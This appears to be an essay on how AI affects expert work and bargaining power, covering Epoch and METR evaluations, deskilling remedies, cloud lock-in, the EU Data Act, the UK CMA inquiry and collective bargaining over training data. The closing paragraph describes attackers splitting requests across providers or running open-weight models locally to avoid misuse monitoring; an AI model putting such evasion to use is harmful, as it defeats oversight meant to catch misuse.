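AI has made its most striking discoveries where results are easy to check. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the pattern of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. AI helped prove it in November 2026, and the proof unsettled many people in the industry, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name had already helped solve other long-open problems. AI therefore does add to general knowledge in mathematics, contrary to the basic version of Acemoglu and colleagues' model, though they acknowledge that games and formal proofs are exceptions.

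Epoch AI, a research organisation, has been testing whether AI can do its employees' jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 office tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The best two models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 came closest, with about 82%. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

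Epoch is one small employer that set its own standard, and the best score rose by 17 points in about a month. Even a model that falls short of the standard can reduce the number of experts a firm needs, if one employee can finish its work. But the result suggests that Epoch's staff have knowledge about good research that the models still lack.

METR, which evaluates AI models, similarly found that models kept improving quickly at tasks software can check, but when it asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

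Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still regard AI as transformative, but expect people and organisations to change more slowly than its abilities improve. The results from Epoch and METR are consistent with such a chasm but don't show that it is growing. Epoch's scores rose quickly, and Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the newest Claude is often as good as an expert, but that the gaps in its abilities have become harder to describe.

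Providers can also narrow the gap by paying experts to write grading rules, which make open-ended work easier to check. Catalini and colleagues expect income to move towards people who can verify AI's work and firms willing to take responsibility for it. They warn against using AI to check AI, because both may miss the same errors. An insurer with 20 years of records showing which claims proved fraudulent has data that a provider can't easily produce, and can charge for it or keep it private.

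Individual experts are in a weaker position, because a provider usually needs only a few of the people who share the same knowledge. They can sell that knowledge repeatedly only if it keeps changing. A provider that pays tax lawyers to explain this year's rules will have to pay someone again when the rules change. But a standard lease hardly changes, so once a few lawyers have written good grading rules for it, the provider may not need another lawyer to work on leases for years.

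## Ways to keep skills and bargaining power

Most proposals assume that firms will delegate work to AI, because a firm that refused would miss out on savings its rivals enjoyed. They are meant to prevent the predicted effects of delegation: loss of skill, transfer of know-how to providers, difficulty leaving a provider, or providers taking a large share of the gains.

### Keeping experts in practice

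A firm can limit deskilling by setting up its AI tools so that people still do part of the thinking. A contract-review tool could offer hints before answers, or ask a lawyer to mark the risky clauses before it shows its own list. In the Turkish school trial, students who got hints showed no detectable harm to their learning. This setup makes reviews slower. A contract might take 35 minutes instead of the 20 it would take if the tool showed its list first. A lawyer in a hurry can also get around the setting by pasting the contract into another chatbot.

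A firm can also reserve some tasks for people. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, suggests that a system that divides work between people and AI should occasionally give people tasks that would otherwise go to AI, purely to maintain their skills. The paper cites the paradox of automation, which Bainbridge described in 1983. Once machines handle the routine cases, people step in only for the hardest ones, without the practice that the routine cases used to give them.

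Suppose an insurer handles 100,000 claims a year, and a claim costs $5 with AI and $60 with an adjuster. Reserving 5% of the claims for adjusters costs an extra 5,000 × $55 = $275,000 a year. If each claim takes an hour, 25 adjusters would each get about four hours of practice a week. By comparison, the firm in the earlier pricing example could justify spending up to $300,000 a year to keep its team as protection against losing its rival provider. For another $25,000 a year, the insurer could also run the reserved claims through AI and measure how often the model and the adjusters disagree.

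Tomašev and colleagues report no trial of having people work without AI from time to time. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors had the AI tool on some days and not on others, which is close to the proposed arrangement, yet their unassisted detection rate still fell. If that fall was a real loss of skill, the days without the tool did not prevent it.

Regular tests without AI would show a firm whether its arrangement works. A law firm could plant ten errors in an old contract and count how many each lawyer finds. For 50 lawyers, two half-day tests a year would take up 50 working days. The tests should cover judgment as well as routine technique, since the airline pilots in the simulator study had more trouble with the thinking than with handling the aircraft. But tests only detect a loss of skill, and if lawyers think their jobs depend on the score, they will prepare for the test, and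 the results will overstate how well they could work without AI on an ordinary day.

Tomašev and colleagues would also make experts explain their decisions when they check AI's work, or write down in advance how a decision might go wrong. But a supervisor who has to approve 400 steps in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and will soon approve them without reading. The researchers therefore want the system to require reasons only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. That depends on the system estimating its own uncertainty well, and they acknowledge that current models tend to be overconfident. They also expect competition to push out slow checks, so they want rules that make some compulsory, for example on financial transactions and health data.

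### Paying for beginners

Beginners need work they can learn from. Tomašev and colleagues propose software that tracks each junior's progress and gives her tasks slightly beyond what she can already do. AI would supply a template or part of the draft, then withdraw this help as she improved. They prefer this to having juniors watch AI work, which they consider too passive.

Allocating tasks better doesn't remove the cost of training, however. In the earlier example, once AI had cut the price of routine work, each accounting trainee cost her firm $80,000 a year, or $240,000 over three years. A government could cover that loss with a subsidy, but some of the money would go to trainees whom firms would have hired anyway. If it subsidised 10,000 trainees, 4,000 of whom firms would have hired without the subsidy, it would spend $2.4 billion for 6,000 additional experts, or $400,000 each. If each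 produces $100,000 a year more than she would have untrained, her extra output would take four years to match the $400,000.

A firm could also take the subsidy and have its trainees approve AI's work all day, which might teach them little. Holding back part of the money until a trainee passes a test without AI would make this harder. An industry could raise the money itself through a levy on all its firms and pay it to those that train, so that a firm could no longer save money by leaving the training to its rivals. Afrouzi and colleagues' plan to tax automation profits and subsidise new tasks is more fully developed, but the evidence for it comes from a model, not from an industry that has tried it.

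The firm and the trainee could instead commit to each other for longer. Suppose she agrees to stay after her training, and they split equally the extra $100,000 a year she then produces. The firm gains $50,000 a year and needs almost five years to recover its $240,000. She helps pay for the training by accepting lower wages than she could earn elsewhere. If she can leave only by repaying the full cost, a bad employer can trap her, and a court might refuse to enforce the agreement. If a new model makes her skill much less valuable in the second year, the firm never gets its money back.

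### Nadella's advice and the swap test

In his June essay, Nadella told companies to build private tests of whether models are improving at what matters to the business, systems that train models on the company's own data, and a searchable store of what the organisation knows, according to The Decoder. In July he said a company should also keep its tests, stored memory, feedback and adapted model weights inside a "trust boundary" it controls, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Nadella Warns of AI's Reverse Information Paradox* reports. A company that does this well can replace the general-purpose model without losing its "company veteran" expertise.

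A law firm could try this on 200 old contracts whose flaws it already knows. It would give its present model and a rival's the same templates, notes and past corrections, and count the contracts in which each finds the main flaw. If the present model succeeds on 90% and the rival on 70%, switching would cost the firm a lot of quality, either because its prompts are tuned to the present model or because the rival is simply worse. Small differences mean little. A score *p* on *n* contracts has a standard error (its typical error from chance) of

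√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* at 90% and *n* at 200, the standard error is about two percentage points, so a gap of two or three points could easily be luck. Halving the error takes four times as many contracts.

Lawyers have to find those flaws and update the set as the law changes. At two hours per contract and $200 an hour, 200 contracts cost $80,000. A firm that has let its experts go can't build such a test or tell whether one it has bought is any good. Nadella's remedy therefore depends on firms keeping the human skill that he assumes they have.

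Owning the records also doesn't stop know-how from reaching the provider, because the model still has to process the prompts. Only a contract, or a model that runs on the firm's own machines, prevents the provider from using those prompts. The advice to own the records does more to make it easier to leave a provider. Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella Argues AI's Next Battleground Is the Ecosystem* (2026) calls it "a sovereignty argument, and a vendor strategy", since Microsoft wants to run the platform on which companies store and use their records.

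### Sofi's reply: the cloud underneath

Sofi thinks the advice is worth taking but incomplete. A firm that follows it needs somewhere to keep its records, run its tests and train its models. In his iPhone comparison, the cloud is the port that everyone's goods have to pass through. If the firm builds its system in a public cloud, it will use that cloud's storage and tools, and moving later can mean rebuilding the system and retraining the people who run it. Microsoft's Foundry service lets customers choose from more than 11,000 models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, but the surrounding tools, billing and deployment stay on Azure.

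The earlier price formula shows how a firm could end up worse off. Suppose that making its models swappable cuts the cost of changing model provider from $4 million to $1 million. Spread over four years, that reduction lowers the maximum its provider can charge by $750,000 a year. But if the new system also raises the cost of leaving the firm's cloud company from $4 million to $12 million, the cloud company can charge up to $2 million a year more before the firm would gain by leaving.

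Sofi doesn't measure the size of this effect. Many firms already keep most of their data in one cloud, so an AI system on top may add little to the cost of leaving. He advises firms to limit their use of services that only one cloud offers, and to keep a second cloud in use where practical. Both cost money, because the firm gives up some convenient tools and its engineers have to maintain two systems.

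### Open-weight models on a firm's own machines

A firm can avoid several of the claimed risks by running an open-weight model on its own hardware. No provider sees its prompts, and none can raise the price, retire the model or change it without notice. An order like the one that shut off Fable 5 for almost three weeks would also be hard to enforce against a copy the firm already has.

The firm pays for hardware whether or not anyone uses it. Suppose the machines, electricity and engineers cost $600,000 a year. American businesses paid an average of 68 cents per million tokens in September 2026, according to the Ramp figures, so the firm would need to process about 880 billion tokens a year to break even. Staff who work ten hours a day, 250 days a year, leave the machines idle 71% of the time. A hosting company can fill those hours with other customers' work, which is a large part of why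 renting is usually cheaper. Small firms will find it easier to run a small model for one routine job than to replace a frontier model altogether.

The firm also has to accept a model that is some months behind the best, and to repeat its fine-tuning whenever it switches to a newer model. It still needs people who can judge its answers.

### The EU Data Act

A customer alone can't make its cloud company easy to leave, so Sofi also looks to regulation. The European Union's Data Act gives customers of cloud services a right to leave and sets time limits for the move.

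| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Notice before the switch begins | Two months at most |
| Moving data and applications | 30 days, or up to seven months if the provider can justify the delay on technical grounds |
| Time to retrieve data afterwards | At least 30 days |
| Provider's fee for the switch, including data-exit fees | None from 12 January 2027 |
| Fee for moving data between two clouds in parallel use | No more than the provider's own cost |

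Customers can also extend the moving period once. After a successful switch, the old provider must erase their data. Providers of basic infrastructure must take reasonable steps to help a customer get equivalent results on the new system. Providers of other services must offer open interfaces for free.

The end of exit fees will make only a modest difference for AI. A law firm with a million contracts of 100 kilobytes each has 100 gigabytes of data, which would cost $10 to move out at ten cents a gigabyte. The fees are an obstacle for a hospital with years of scans, but nearly all of the law firm's switching cost comes from other things. Nordqvist (2026), in *EU cloud switching fees end in January*, lists what customers will still pay for, including engineers to reconnect and test applications, two providers during the changeover, and new versions of features the new system lacks.

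Providers may still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early if they disclosed it beforehand (DLA Piper, 2025). A multi-year deal like those Anthropic offers could therefore remain expensive to leave. DLA Piper reads the switching rules as covering software that customers rent online, so many AI products probably fall under them.

The Act is weakest where a firm's expertise is most deeply built into a model. Providers don't have to hand over trade secrets or assets protected by intellectual property rights. A provider could probably refuse on these grounds to release a fine-tuned version of its closed model, because the new weights contain most of the old ones. The ban on switching charges also doesn't apply to services that a provider has mostly custom-built for one customer and doesn't sell widely.

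The EU may widen these exemptions. A proposed package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, would free smaller providers and older custom-made services from most switching duties. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* says basic infrastructure would stay covered and the ban on charges would remain. A draft committee opinion in the European Parliament (2026) accepts that small companies need some relief, but warns that broad exemptions would weaken customers' right to move their data.

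### Britain's cloud inquiry

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has found that few cloud customers switch providers. The law firm Mills & Reeve puts the share at less than 1%, and reports that Amazon and Microsoft each have up to 40% of British spending on cloud services. The CMA identified obstacles to switching, including exit fees, systems that don't work well together and discounts for committed spending, although some customers may stay because they are satisfied. In July 2025 it concluded that Amazon and Microsoft both had significant market power.

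The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider using its strongest powers, which allow it to impose binding rules. In March 2026 the CMA chose voluntary commitments instead (Kirkwood, 2026, *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation*). Both companies agreed to drop exit fees for customers who switch, for at least 180 days, and to lower the fees for using several clouds together. This was quicker than a formal case, but the companies could agree to the easy changes and refuse the rest.

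Microsoft's pricing of software licences, for example, makes its cloud harder to replace, even though Nadella advises firms to make their models easy to replace. The CMA found that Microsoft charges Amazon and Google much more for some of its business software than it charges customers on its own cloud, so running that software on a rival's cloud costs more. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), Microsoft had made no material progress on this.

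In October the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) said AWS and Microsoft could both do more to remove the remaining barriers in cloud services, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026). On the same day it proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would let it impose binding rules there. A final decision is due in 2027, and the CMA may do further work on cloud licensing and AI features, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026).

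AI may help customers switch clouds more than the fee cuts do. The CMA expects coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching, at least somewhat. This work is the main cost that neither the Data Act nor the voluntary commitments remove.

### Bargaining together over information

Switching rules help firms that buy AI, but not the people whose writing, code and expert judgment went into the models. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that journalists, researchers and other producers of information pool their rights and let a trusted organisation negotiate with AI companies. The organisation could bargain over payment, what companies may do with the information, and what they must report.

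In the earlier example, a provider needs only five of 500 tax lawyers. If the lawyers' know-how is worth $10 million to the provider and each lawyer bargains alone, the provider can offer five of them $5,000 each, because anyone who refuses is easy to replace. If all 500 instead refuse to deal separately, their representative can ask for up to $10 million, or $20,000 per lawyer. The provider would pay, and would probably pass some of the cost on to its customers.

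The plan fails if five lawyers abandon it. It also fails if the provider can learn the same things from public text without permission, so Vincent and colleagues want producers to block such access as far as they can. They see antitrust law as the biggest obstacle, because competitors who agree on terms may look like a cartel, and they ask regulators to declare these arrangements legal. They concede in a footnote that collective action could go too far and create "labor cartel" conditions, which would also be bad for markets.

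Some advocates of collective bargaining doubt that other remedies are enough. AI companies can use their political influence to resist regulation, and governments struggle to coordinate it across borders. Open models help less if closed models remain more capable, or if only companies with a lot of capital can profit from open ones. These objections are reasonable, but collective bargaining has similar problems. AI companies could lobby against an antitrust exemption for it, or train their models in a country that doesn't recognise the exemption.

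Vincent and colleagues argue for a position but don't test it. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books, which shows that authors can win a lot of money as a group. But their lawsuit was about how Anthropic got the books, and it gives them no continuing say over how companies train on their work.

### When remedies conflict

Paying information producers could leave fewer providers in the market. In the earlier example, one provider sold six billion tasks and its rival one billion. If each had to pay a flat $3 billion for training data, the cost per task would rise by 50 cents for the large provider and by $3 for the small one. A fee per task would raise that cost equally for both. Vincent and colleagues instead suggest making data pools free for everyone except the market leaders.

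Software that helps juniors learn has to record what a trainee tried, where she went wrong and how a senior colleague corrected her, so that it can choose the right task for her. Her employer could use the same records to train a model that replaces them both. The two of them would need a promise about how long the employer keeps the records and what it may do with them.

Privacy can conflict with safety, as it did when Anthropic began keeping customers' prompts to detect misuse. Letting customers hold the monitoring data partly solves this, but it works badly if the customer is misusing the model.

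Easy switching also makes misuse harder to monitor. An attacker can split his requests among several providers so that none of them sees the whole plan, unless they share information about their customers, which many customers are trying to prevent. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on his own machine, no provider sees any of his requests.
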